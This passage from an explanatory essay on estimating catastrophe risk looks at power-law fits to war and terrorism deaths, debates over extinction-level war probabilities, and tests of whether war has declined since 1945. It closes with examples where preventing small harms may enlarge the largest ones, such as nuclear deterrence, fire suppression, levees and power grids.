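| Cut-off at the whole population | 21 million |
| Smooth approach to the whole population | 30 million |
| Everyone dies in any war that would pass the cap | 34 million |

With the smooth approach, about 63% of the shadow mean comes from wars deadlier, relative to population, than any of the 565 in the record. About 44% of the shadow mean comes from wars that kill more than half of humanity, and the fit gives each conflict a roughly 1 in 445 chance of being that deadly. The record contains no direct evidence about wars in either range.

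A forecaster who thinks a war could kill more than half of humanity has good reason to put the mean above 17.7 million. One who is sure that no war could do so gets a figure slightly below the sample mean, because the record already includes the Three Kingdoms wars. So although most records understate the mean, this one may not.

### The chance of an attack as large as 11 September 2001

Terrorism is a better test of these methods because the records contain thousands of attacks and the question requires less extrapolation. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) puts the death toll of the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 at 2,749. The next largest attack in its data, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people. The paper estimates the probability of at least one attack as large as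 the one on New York between 1968 and 2007.

Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide. They removed the New York attack so that it would not influence the estimate of its own probability. They then drew a new set of attacks at random from the rest, with replacement, fitted a curve to those that killed at least ten people, and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill at least 2,749 people. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the estimate depended on which attacks happened to be in the record.

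A power law with a tail exponent of 1.4 fitted well. The log-normal and the stretched exponential, which eventually fall faster than any power law, also fitted well, and statistical tests could not distinguish between the three. Clauset and Woodard therefore reported results for each. They also ran a version of the power law in which they re-estimated the threshold for every sample.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
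|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Under the first power law, each attack has about a 2.7 in 100,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number this large is 0.36, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30%. The headline range of 11–35% covers only the central estimates, and the four intervals together run from 6% to 67%. Even a 6% chance is too high to call such an attack a freak event. An analyst in 2000 who took the deadliest attack so far as the worst case would have badly underestimated how many people an attack could kill.

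The choice of reference class makes the estimates less reliable than the intervals suggest. International attacks, in which the attacker and target come from different countries, make up 12% of the data and have a heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.93. Using only these attacks, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 48% chance of one as large as the attack on New York, which is higher than their estimate for all attacks. The true chance can't be higher for international attacks than for all attacks, because the full data set includes them. At least one of the estimates must be wrong, probably because a single curve doesn't describe two kinds of attack with different tails very well.

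Their forecast for 2012–2021 depended at least as much on the number of attacks as on the tail. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about the level of 2007, the three models gave a 19–46% chance of another attack that size. At 400 a year the range was 4–12%, and at 10,000 it was 64–94%. These figures assume that the distribution of severity stays the same when the number of attacks changes.

### Extrapolating from wars to human extinction

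An attack that killed 2,749 people is about five and a half times as deadly as the next largest in the data, while a war that killed everyone would be about a hundred times as deadly as the Second World War. Stephen Clare, who has written a series on the risk of great-power war, nevertheless used a power law to estimate the chance of such a war before 2100.

1. Wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths have started about once every two years. At that rate there would be 38.5 of them in the 77 years from 2023 to 2099.
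2. A power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to battle deaths since 1816 gives each war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. Clare doubled this to 6 in 10,000, since wars kill civilians as well as soldiers.
3. If the risk of war has not changed, the chance of at least one extinction-level war is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^38.5, or 2.3%.
4. If war has become less likely since 1945, Clare assumed 80% fewer wars and half the chance that each leads to extinction. That leaves 7.7 wars at 3 in 10,000 each, or 0.23%.
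5. He gave the first possibility a weight of 35% and the second 65%. The weighted average is 0.95%.

His own judgement was a little more cautious. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the first post of the series, gives a range of 0.1% to 1%.

The estimate depends mostly on the second step. A power law that starts at 1,000 deaths needs a tail exponent of about 0.51 to give a 3 in 10,000 chance that a war kills 8 billion people. At that exponent, a war at least twice as large is only 30% less likely. If the exponent were 0.6, the chance would fall to 1 in 14,000 per war, and at 0.7 to 1 in 68,000. Published fits to battle deaths, which Clare and a co-author later reviewed, have exponents from 0.35 to 0.74. With the same starting point of 1,000 deaths, these exponents would give chances from 1 in 260 to 1 in 128,000.

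A power law may also not be the right curve. Only two of the works in the review compared it with alternatives, and both found others that fitted about as well. The data on battle deaths leave out many non-European countries in the nineteenth century, and the distribution may have changed since then. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law fitted to all wars would imply. Their explanations include growing public pressure to end a war as more of the population is drawn in, and limits on the number of countries, alliances and fronts and on how much fighting governments can manage at once.

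Another objection is that even if the power law holds for every war so far, it must fail at some larger size, perhaps well before extinction. It implies that a war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion, but 80 billion deaths is impossible because there aren't that many people. The power law could fail much earlier because a war becomes harder to continue as it kills the people fighting it, and some populations are remote from any likely front.

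Clare and his co-author found the proposed limits on escalation only partly convincing. Nineteenth-century armies could not have killed everyone even if they had tried, but nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons may have removed that technological limit. This is a reason not to rule out extinction, though it doesn't support any particular probability, and Scouras argues against the claim that nuclear war could kill everyone.

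### Estimates millions of times lower

Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, used a different record and reached a far lower figure. His data were yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of the world's population. The record is very incomplete for earlier centuries, so he scaled the deaths up using Peter Brecke's guesses of how many it had captured. Brecke, who compiled the record, put its coverage at only 3–5% of deaths in 1400 and about 90% by 1900, but warned that these numbers were little better than wild guesses.

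Grilo fitted power laws to progressively smaller groups of the deadliest years. Fitting the deadliest 48% of years gave about the same extinction risk as Clare's estimate, which works out at 0.0124% a year. Fitting only the 32 deadliest years gave 8.98 × 10⁻¹² a year, about 14 million times lower. The two fits differed only in the threshold for how deadly a year had to be to be included. Once yearly deaths exceed about 0.1% of the world's population, higher tolls become rare much faster than they do below that level. Grilo prefers the higher threshold because extinction lies at the far end of the tail.

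His principle is sound, but the 32 years he uses don't each represent an independent war. After his correction for missing deaths, the worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War. In each of the thirty or so deadliest years, war killed between about 0.6% and 1% of the world's population, and many of these years probably belong to that one war. Years from the same war are likely to have similar death tolls, which would make the tail look steeper than it is. The fit then extrapolates from this narrow range to the death of everyone, a toll about a hundred times larger.

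Grilo also fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of years. The median annual probability of extinction was zero, and the 95th percentile was 5%. He rejects the 5% figure because humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries at that rate. The generalised Pareto distribution gave 0.035% a year, nearly three times Clare's figure. Grilo discounts this result too, because the curve fits the tail badly on a graph, although its numerical score was slightly better than the ordinary power law's.

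Grilo's earlier analysis, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, used combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 to estimate the annual probability of extinction from war at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one extinction in 16 trillion years. In the discussion below it, Clare conceded that his own estimate was very likely too high and that he should have allowed for other distributions, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected. With 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, and wars involving or threatening to involve nuclear powers, Clare found it hard to believe that humanity would destroy itself only once in trillions of years. He also doubted that wars before 1900, which could not have spread across the globe as the Second World War did, belong in the same distribution as wars today. Grilo replied that deaths as a share of population show no clear upward trend despite better weapons, and that his figure was a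 starting point based on past wars, not his final estimate of the risk.

Much of the disagreement between Grilo and Clare is about how to combine models. Grilo takes the median, so a few high estimates have no effect, while Clare prefers some form of average. In Grilo's analysis, 33 of the distributions gave risks below 10⁻¹³ a year, and adding a 34th that gave 0.02% raised the simple average to about 6 in a million. Grilo considers this a fault of the average because a badly fitting model should get much less than 1/34 of the weight.

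He is right that equal weights are hard to defend, but even a small weight on the higher estimate can dominate the expected cost. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance that Clare's estimate of 0.0124% a year is correct and treats the risk as zero otherwise, the combined risk is about 1.2 in a million a year, roughly 20 million times Grilo's figure of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. To get down to Grilo's figure, the forecaster would have to give Clare's model about a 1 in 2 billion chance of being right. Six centuries of incomplete records seem unlikely to justify that much confidence that the model is wrong.

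## How to tell whether catastrophes have become rarer

Researchers disagree about whether war has become less dangerous since 1945, and Clare's estimate of the risk of an extinction-level war depended partly on the answer. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after the Second World War the *long peace*, and no war since has killed nearly as many people as that war did. This could be due to lower risk or to luck, and there are too few large wars on record to distinguish the two easily.

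### What Pinker claimed

The best-known case for a decline is *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) by the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argues that many kinds of violence, from homicide to war, have declined over history. He also argues that the great powers and developed countries have largely stopped fighting each other since 1945, and that conflicts of all kinds have become less deadly since the Cold War. He mostly measures violence relative to population. He is cautious about the future and does not claim a huge war has become impossible.

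For war, a forecaster has to test three claims separately:

- Wars have become less frequent, so the yearly rate λ is lower.
- Wars have become smaller, so the mean severity E[X] is lower.
- The average person is less likely to die in a war, so λ × E[X] divided by world population is lower.

The third claim can be true when the first two are false. World population nearly tripled between 1950 and 2015. If wars had come as often and killed as many people, each person's risk of dying in one would have fallen by almost two-thirds, while expected deaths stayed the same.

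Each claim can also be about either past deaths or the underlying risk. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, cite the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining in Europe. His evidence included nearly forty years of peace before the most recent hostilities. He was right about those years, but the century that followed was the deadliest in history.

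### The test for no change

The usual test assumes that large wars follow a Poisson process whose rate has not changed. If the average wait between them is W years, the chance of t years without one is

e^(−t/W).

When this chance is below 5%, statisticians conventionally reject the assumption of no change and call the result significant.

In Cirillo and Taleb's two-thousand-year record, the average wait between conflicts that killed at least 5 million people is 93 years. The chance of 60 quiet years is therefore e^(−60/93), or about 52%, even if the risk never changed. The same calculation for their other thresholds gives:

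| Deaths in the conflict | Average wait | Chance of 60 quiet years if nothing changed | Quiet years needed for a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 or more | 24 years | 8% | 71 |
| 1 million or more | 34 years | 17% | 102 |
| 5 million or more | 93 years | 52% | 279 |
| 10 million or more | 133 years | 64% | 399 |
| 50 million or more | 346 years | 84% | 1,035 |

If governments had abolished wars with 5 million deaths in 1955, the test would still have given 52% sixty years later, and nobody could have rejected the assumption of no change. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. Here the power is zero for a reduction of any size, because no possible result from 60 years could be significant, so failing to find a decline with this test is no evidence that there wasn't one.

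The quiet years are weak evidence that such wars have become rarer. They are 1.4 times as likely if the rate has halved as if it has stayed at one in 93 years, and 1.9 times as likely if such wars have become impossible. Someone who was undecided beforehand between a halved rate and an unchanged one should now favour the halved rate only slightly.

In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), the economist Michael Spagat imagines that in 1945 the rate of wars with 10 million deaths fell from one per century to one every 500 years. He points out that it would take hundreds of years to notice the change from the dates and sizes of wars alone. The test above would require 300 years without such a war, and even at the lower rate the chance of that is only 55%. One such war in that time would raise the requirement to about 474 years.

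If researchers lower the threshold to include smaller wars, they can tell sooner whether wars have become rarer. But as with floods, a trend in the smaller events may not extend to the largest.

### Problems with the 93-year average

The 52% figure also depends on the baseline period. In the year 60, when the first conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's record began, the world had about 195 million people. A war with 5 million deaths would have killed 2.6% of them, compared with 0.07% of the world's population in 2015. Such wars were probably rarer in ancient times for that reason alone, and historians may have missed some. Including those centuries in the average makes the recent quiet look less unusual than a more modern baseline would.

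The waits between wars suggest that the rate was not constant over the whole period. At a constant rate, they would differ from their 93-year mean by about 68 years on average (the mean times 2/e). The recorded waits differ from it by an average of 114 years, so the wars are more bunched than expected at a constant rate.

Scaling death tolls to today's population shortens the average wait between wars above the threshold to 35 years, which lowers the probability of 60 years without one to 18%. But scaling also changes which wars count. A war in 1965 would have needed only about 2.3 million deaths to pass the threshold, and some estimates for the Vietnam War are higher, so the 60 years may include a war that counts.

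Cirillo and Taleb tested more directly whether the rate was constant, using only conflicts since 1500, for which the records are better. If the rate is constant, the waits between wars should follow an exponential distribution, one wait should not predict the next, and equal periods should contain similar numbers of wars. They found no significant departure from any of these. However, their later plot of conflicts per 20-year period since 1500 rises over time, which they say could be due to better reporting. If historians have recorded a growing share of wars, a steady count would mean that the actual rate had fallen.

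They write that the data are neither for nor against a structural change and that "we cannot say", which is a fair reading of a test with so little power. But elsewhere they conclude that humanity is as warlike as ever, which does not follow from that test.

### Comparing the periods before and after a break

Fitting one model to the whole record can hide a recent change. *On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) illustrates this with a coin that has a 50% chance of landing heads for 500 tosses and a 30% chance for the next 65. The total number of heads would probably look consistent with a coin that was fair throughout, but comparing the last 65 tosses with the first 500 would very probably reveal the change. Researchers can do the same for war by choosing a year when the risk may have changed and comparing the wars before and after it.

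*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) compares how often large wars occurred before and after the start of 1940, using Correlates of War data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It defines a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

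To find out how surprising the relative peace after the Second World War was, Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed. He kept the years in which the 95 wars in his data began and gave each war a size drawn at random, with replacement, from the recorded sizes. Most of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

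A simpler calculation gives slightly more support to a decline. If the 24 large wars had been spread at random over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 would be about 10%. But most of the apparent decline comes from including the ten large wars that began between 1914 and 1939. From 1823 to 1913 there were nine, or one every ten years, which isn't much more frequent than after 1939.

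Clauset's model also gives a 43% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in the next hundred years. This figure depends on a single event, because only one of the 95 wars was that large. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, which is about 52 wars in a century. If each has a 1 in 95 chance of being that large, the chance of at least one is almost the same as the model's estimate. The estimate is reasonable if the risk has stayed the same, but it can't help us decide whether the risk has changed.

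### How moving the break by five years changes the result

Spagat and van Weezel changed Clauset's analysis by dividing battle deaths by world population, adding civil wars, and trying both 1945 and 1950 as the break. They also preferred the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch's list of wars to the Correlates of War list. For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War project in practice left out states without formal diplomatic relations with Britain and France, and so missed conflicts such as the three Anglo-Afghan wars. Gleditsch's list has 574 wars between 1816 and 2007, compared with 474 of all types in the Correlates of War data.

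Their test works as follows. Of the 362 wars that began by 1945, only the Second World War killed at least 781 people in battle per 100,000 of the world's population. If nothing changed, each of the 212 later wars had a 1 in 362 chance of being that deadly. The chance that none of them was is

(1 − 1/362)^212 = 56%.

Lowering the threshold to the size of the First World War, 499 deaths per 100,000, adds a second early war and reduces the figure to 31%. At the size of the American Civil War, 52 per 100,000, the figure is 17%. Lowering the threshold again to include the next largest war, the second phase of the Chinese Civil War, raises the figure to 47% because that war began after 1945.

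Spagat and van Weezel repeated the calculation for every size of war. With the break at 1945, most results suggested a decline, but none was significant. With the break at 1950, many p-values were below 5% and some were below 1%. The results differ largely because the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War began between the two dates. Moving the break to 1950 puts both in the earlier period, along with the rest of the eight deadliest wars relative to population.

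If the order of the wars were random, the chance of all eight falling in the earlier period would be about 3%. But this result depends on the threshold, because the next three wars on the list, in Vietnam, between Iran and Iraq, and in South Sudan, all began after 1950. A researcher who sees where the large wars fall before choosing the break and the threshold can easily find a small probability by chance. The result would be more convincing if there were a historical reason to choose 1950 in advance.

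The choice of dataset turned out to matter much less than the other changes:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the evidence for a decline |
|---|---|
| Break at 1950 instead of 1945 | Much stronger |
| Deaths relative to population instead of total deaths | Much stronger, and essential to the result |
| All wars instead of only wars between states | Stronger, mainly because there are more wars |
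| Gleditsch's list instead of the Correlates of War | Little difference |

Including civil wars is also debatable. Clauset leaves them out because they have different causes from wars between states and fewer of them become very large, so including them could make a change in the mix of wars look like a change in the risk of the worst ones.

### Letting the data choose the year

Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, estimated the break year from the data instead of choosing it, and calculated how uncertain that estimate was. They used the same 95 interstate wars as Clauset but modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths, including ordinary wars. The most likely break year was 1950, and they found evidence that wars after the break tended to be less deadly.

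The team's own work leaves the year of the change uncertain. According to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an account from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, their first analysis put the clearest break at 1965. Hjort later told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that the change could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. He still saw a clear difference between the earlier and later wars.

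Mathematicians at the University of York used a method that can find several breaks. They detected one improvement in the 1830s and another over roughly the past 30 years. We would expect several possible dates if the risk had changed gradually or more than once, but also if breaks were fitted to a noisy series, so the disagreement over dates does little to show which explanation is right.

Cunen and colleagues studied ordinary wars as well as huge ones, which gave them more data to detect a change. But ordinary wars can become less deadly without any change in the risk of a huge one. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War have killed a quarter as many people as those before it. Expected deaths per war would also have fallen to a quarter only if the chance of the very largest wars had fallen in proportion.

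Cirillo and Taleb argue against Pinker that it is incoherent to say violence has fallen but the risk of extreme wars may not have, because extreme wars largely determine the mean. They are right about expected deaths. But if Pinker claims only that fewer people have died relative to population, he can consistently say that the risk of extreme wars may not have fallen.

### Whether to divide by population

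Scaling by population affects the result so much because the absolute sizes of wars have changed little. Spagat and van Weezel found tail exponents for interstate wars of 0.54 up to 1945 and 0.55 afterwards. They point out that their result doesn't refute Clauset's, since wars can get smaller relative to population while their absolute sizes stay the same.

Dividing by population is right for estimating an individual's chance of dying in a war. Whether it is right for estimating the expected number of deaths depends on how death tolls change as population grows. If they rise in proportion to world population, a medieval war should count as several times larger today, and the recent record looks like an improvement. If they rise less than that, scaling exaggerates past wars. Clauset argues that proportional scaling implies that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled.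 Population surely has some effect on the size of wars, but nobody has shown that the effect is proportional.

Scaling old death tolls to today's population also magnifies errors in the records and disagreements about what counts as one war. Pinker treated the Mongol invasions, which lasted more than a century and a quarter, as one event. Cirillo and Taleb report that historians divide them into 12 to 55 conflicts. Grouping them makes medieval wars look larger and fewer, and scaling their death tolls increases the contrast with modern wars.

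### More conflicts, but fewer deaths than in the worst years

Bear Braumoeller, whose power law Clare used, examined the frequency and deadliness of war separately in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force against each other relative to their opportunities to do so. This rate showed no long decline before the end of the Cold War, but dropped afterward. He found no general downward trend in how deadly wars become once they start. His results support part of Pinker's claim about recent decades but give little reason to think the next war would be less likely to escalate than past wars.

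The number of conflicts has since risen. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its series began in 1946. It recorded nearly 160,000 deaths from organised violence that year, including attacks on civilians and fighting between non-state groups, or about 2 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. The Korean War alone killed an average of about 12 per 100,000 in battle each year.

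These figures count against the claim that conflicts are becoming less frequent, but they are consistent with a lower risk of death per person than in the early 1950s. They contain almost no information about the chance of a war with tens of millions of deaths, whether a year has a record number of small conflicts or very few.

### Causes as evidence

Pinker answers the statistical objection by arguing that the case for a decline doesn't depend only on counting wars. He points to the spread of democracy, trade, international organisations and human rights, which he thinks has made leaders and populations less willing to fight. An article from Sense About Science USA defends this approach. In it, Spagat argues that Cirillo and Taleb assume an unchanging process and then accept only one kind of evidence against it, which accumulates so slowly that it could hardly change their minds.

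He is right that a forecaster should use evidence about causes. For example, we can conclude without another century of data that the United States is unlikely to fight another civil war over slavery. In *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* (Nautilus), Clauset also accepts that a model with information about who fights, where and why might establish a change in less than 100 to 140 years.

But causal arguments can be wrong, and the causes can reverse. Democracies can become autocracies, alliances can break up and trade can shrink. Clauset also suggests that economic integration may provoke nationalism, which makes war more likely. Spagat wrote in 2015 that it was far-fetched to imagine Europe descending into another world war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven years later showed that a large war between European states was still possible, though it didn't prove him wrong. Cirillo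 and Taleb compare such explanations to those economists gave for the "great moderation", the economic stability that Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described in 2004. A financial crisis followed in 2007.

Forecasters can use Bayes's theorem to combine evidence about causes with the record of quiet years. Suppose a forecaster judges from the causes that there is a 75% chance that the rate of wars with 5 million deaths has halved, and a 25% chance that it is still one every 93 years. Sixty quiet years are 1.4 times as likely if the rate has halved, so they raise the probability that it has halved from 75% to about 81%. The judgement about causes lowers the forecaster's expected rate to 62.5% of the old rate, and the quiet years lower it only slightly further, to about 60%.

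## When small harms become rarer and the largest possible harm grows

Even proof that wars have become rarer would not show that expected deaths have fallen, because the remaining wars could be deadlier. In the two-disaster world, suppose small disasters fall from ten a year to two and still kill 1,000 people each, while the death toll of the once-a-century disaster grows from 10 million to 20 million.

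| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from small disasters | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year from large disasters | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected deaths a year in total | 110,000 | 202,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | 10,000 | 2,000 |

A typical year now has 80% fewer deaths, but expected deaths have risen by 84% because the large disaster has doubled in size. Growth of just 8%, to 10.8 million deaths, would have offset the 8,000 lives a year saved from small disasters.

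### Splitting a trend into frequency and severity

Expected cost is λ × E[X], so it changes by the factor for frequency times the factor for mean severity. Here the number of disasters a year falls to about a fifth, from 10.01 to 2.01, and mean deaths per disaster rise about ninefold, from about 11,000 to about 100,500. Multiplying the two factors gives the 84% increase.

The ninefold rise in mean severity is misleading, because the large disaster only doubled in size. The rest of the rise comes from having fewer small disasters, which makes large ones a bigger share of all disasters. If the large disaster had stayed at 10 million deaths, mean severity would still have risen 4.6-fold, even though expected deaths would have fallen to 102,000. A rise in mean severity is therefore not evidence that any kind of event has become worse.

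A forecaster can avoid this mistake by sorting events into size classes and following frequency and severity within each:

expected cost = λ_small × E[X_small] + λ_large × E[X_large].

The drawback is that the second term usually matters most and has the fewest events behind it.

### Karnofsky's test on violence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether violence has followed this pattern. He found most of Pinker's *Better Angels* convincing, but noticed that Pinker's chart of falling homicide left out deaths from wars and atrocities. He tried to include them in GiveWell's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?* (2015), which he later revised as Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*.

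His indicator was the violent death rate, the number of deaths from all violence per 100,000 people per year. For wars and atrocities, he used Matthew White's list of the hundred deadliest in history, which was close to Pinker's main source. He spread each event's deaths evenly over the years it lasted and divided by world population.

| Century | Deaths per 100,000 people a year | Largest event (share of the century's deaths) |
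|---|---|---|
| 5th BC to 12th AD | 2 to 38 (average 10) | varies |
| 13th | 98 | Genghis Khan's conquests (90%) |
| 14th | 55 | Timur's conquests (56%) |
| 15th | 21 | Timur's conquests (29%) |
| 16th | 30 | Atlantic slave trade (30%) |
| 17th | 105 | Fall of the Ming dynasty (48%) |
| 18th | 33 | Famines in British India (34%) |
| 19th | 45 | Taiping Rebellion (36%) |
| 20th | 81 | Second World War (33%) |

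The average from the 13th century onwards is 58, nearly six times the earlier average, with no clear trend among the later centuries.

Everyday violence became rarer, at least in Europe. Estimates based mostly on court records put the European homicide rate at 32 per 100,000 people in the 13th and 14th centuries, 41 in the 15th and about 3 in the 18th. Karnofsky suspects the early figures are too low because courts missed many killings. Rates reached about 100 in 14th-century Oxford and 17th-century America. He therefore assumed a worldwide rate of 100 before the 13th century. In the main version of his estimate, the rate then fell in Europe from about 1300 and elsewhere from the early 19th century.

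Under these assumptions, the total before the 13th century is about 110. If homicide outside Europe fell in a straight line from 1800 to today's level, the world rate averaged about 30 in the 20th century, so that century's total is also about 110. But the direction of the trend depends on the early homicide rate, which nobody measured. If it was only as high as the medieval European records suggest, the early total is about 42, and the 20th century was at least twice as violent.

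In 2015 Karnofsky concluded that larger atrocities had significantly, though probably not fully, offset the fall in everyday violence. In the Cold Takes version he thought it plausible that they had offset most or all of that fall. He used the same table of atrocities both times, so the difference comes from his judgement.

Karnofsky admits that the death tolls are uncertain. White attributes 40 million deaths to Genghis Khan, but another estimate is 11–15 million, which would cut the 13th-century rate from 98 to about 40. With White's older figure for the An Lushan rebellion, the 8th century would be the bloodiest of all. Karnofsky also accepts that many early atrocities are missing, but he doubts that any were huge, since deaths drop steeply after the worst one to three events in each century. This reply is weaker than it looks because White ranked events by number of deaths. The ancient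 world had far fewer people, so an ancient war could kill the same share of humanity as a modern one and still not make the list. The cut-off makes early centuries look more peaceful and helps to produce the steep drop.

In the comments on the GiveWell post, David Roodman questioned whether the famines under Stalin and Mao count as violence, since they arose from changes in economic rules. Karnofsky answered that he and Pinker had both left that decision to White. Removing all deaths attributed to the two regimes would lower the 20th-century rate from 81 to about 57. Another commenter objected that the boundaries between centuries are arbitrary. Karnofsky had tried a rolling hundred-year window and found very similar results.

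Karnofsky suggests that growing state power explains both trends, because a strong state suppresses private killing and can also organise killing on a huge scale. The evidence for that link is thin, because the early fall in homicide appears in European records, while the Mongol conquests, Timur's wars and the fall of the Ming took place mostly in Asia. A common cause would be easier to believe if both changes had happened in the same states. He also suggests that the pattern continues today, with little everyday violence but growing potential damage from pandemics, climate change and AI. His table contains only past harm, so it can't be used to test this.

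### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons can more directly make wars both rarer and larger. A government has a strong reason to avoid even a minor clash with a nuclear rival, because it could escalate. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war against each other during the Cold War, but they built tens of thousands of warheads that would have made one far deadlier. Deterrence doesn't prevent every small war, though. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

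Nuclear deterrence lowers expected deaths only if it reduces the rate of war by a larger factor than it raises the deaths per war. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight once every 50 years and kill 50 million people each time, or a million a year on average. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million, deterrence has to make war more than ten times rarer to lower that average. One war every 500 years would leave it at a million deaths a year, and one every 200 years would raise it to 2.5 million.

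The peace since 1945 is too short to distinguish between these two rates, because a peace of that length is less than 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one.

### Fire suppression

Firefighters put out small, mild fires much more easily than large, intense ones. According to *The fire suppression bias*, the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the other 1% account for 98% of the burned area.

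Suppression can make the remaining fires worse in two ways. Wood and brush that would have burned in a mild fire accumulate as fuel for a later one. Even without extra fuel, the fires that escape suppression are mostly those that burn in extreme weather. This selection effect is hard to isolate in real records because almost no landscape is free of suppression. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) instead simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only how hard firefighters tried to stop them.

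Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires produced 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. The share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. As the simulated climate became drier, burned area grew by 5% a year with maximum suppression and by 1.8% without it.

However, the total burned area was smaller with suppression. Much of the increase in concentration comes from the same effect as in the two-disaster example, where removing small events raises average severity without making the large events larger. Suppression would raise expected cost only if the extra damage from severe fires outweighed the damage avoided by burning less land, which we can't tell from burned area alone. Kreider and colleagues also simulated suppressing intense fires more heavily than mild ones, where suppression was possible. This policy reduced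 the share of burned area that burned at high severity by about 15–17% compared with no suppression, so the problem is which fires people put out.

Evidence from real landscapes is mixed. In California's shrublands, Moritz found that fire suppression affected small fires more than large ones and did not cause large fires in the long run. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, which describes his work, found a larger role for suppression in Catalonia.

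### Levees

Levees hold back ordinary floods, which encourages people to build on low-lying land, so more people and property are in the way when a flood overtops the levees. The geographer Gilbert White described this in the 1940s, according to *Sociohydrology*.

New Orleans is the best-known case. Kates, Colten and colleagues counted 27 major floods and hurricane disasters in the city's 288 years (*Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, 2007). After each one the city rebuilt, often expanded, and often raised its levees to match the last storm. Engineers doubled the protected area after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, and officials justified the cost by the expected benefits of new development there. When Hurricane Katrina broke the floodwalls in 2005, water covered about 80% of the city. The storm killed an estimated 1,570 people in Louisiana and cost the city $40–50 billion.

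There is good evidence that levees encourage building. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new US levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas, and that the effect faded over the following decades.

A levee can reduce the expected loss from floods even if it encourages more building. Suppose frequent floods cost a town an average of $10 million a year, and a 1-in-200-year flood would cost $1 billion, which adds $5 million a year to the expected loss. A levee that stops only the frequent floods cuts the expected loss from $15 million to $5 million a year. To cancel that benefit, the levee would have to make the town's property worth three times what it would otherwise have been. If the levee raised annual growth in property value from 2% to 3%, that would take more than a century. Katrina is good evidence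 that levees can enlarge a catastrophe, but Kates and colleagues did not calculate what New Orleans would have lost without levees.

Levees could also increase deaths by making people complacent. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compared four areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Population had grown faster where protection was stronger. In the 2017 flood, three people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and one per 100,000 in the unprotected one. The urban rates were two per 100,000 in the better-protected town and one in the other. The areas had populations of 68,000 to 160,000, so these rates represent about three deaths at most in any area, and a single accident could have changed the comparison. Ferdous and colleagues advise caution, partly because literacy and other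 conditions also differed.

### Power grids

When a line in a power grid fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail too. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) describes how a grid can drift towards the point where such failures spread widely. Slowly rising demand uses up spare capacity, and engineers upgrade the system in response to failures. If they prevent small blackouts without adding capacity, they may have no failures to prompt an upgrade, and the grid may become more exposed to a large blackout.

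The historical evidence for this is limited. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) cites a finding that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. A flat trend while demand was growing is consistent with the theory, but also with prevention that only kept pace with demand. The theory also doesn't imply that all prevention backfires. *Topological Analysis and Mitigation Strategies for Cascading Failures in Power Grid Networks* (2012) describes modelling in which some sensible measures had adverse effects, but others, such as adding spare generating capacity, reduced the risk of large blackouts.

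### When one cause reduces both

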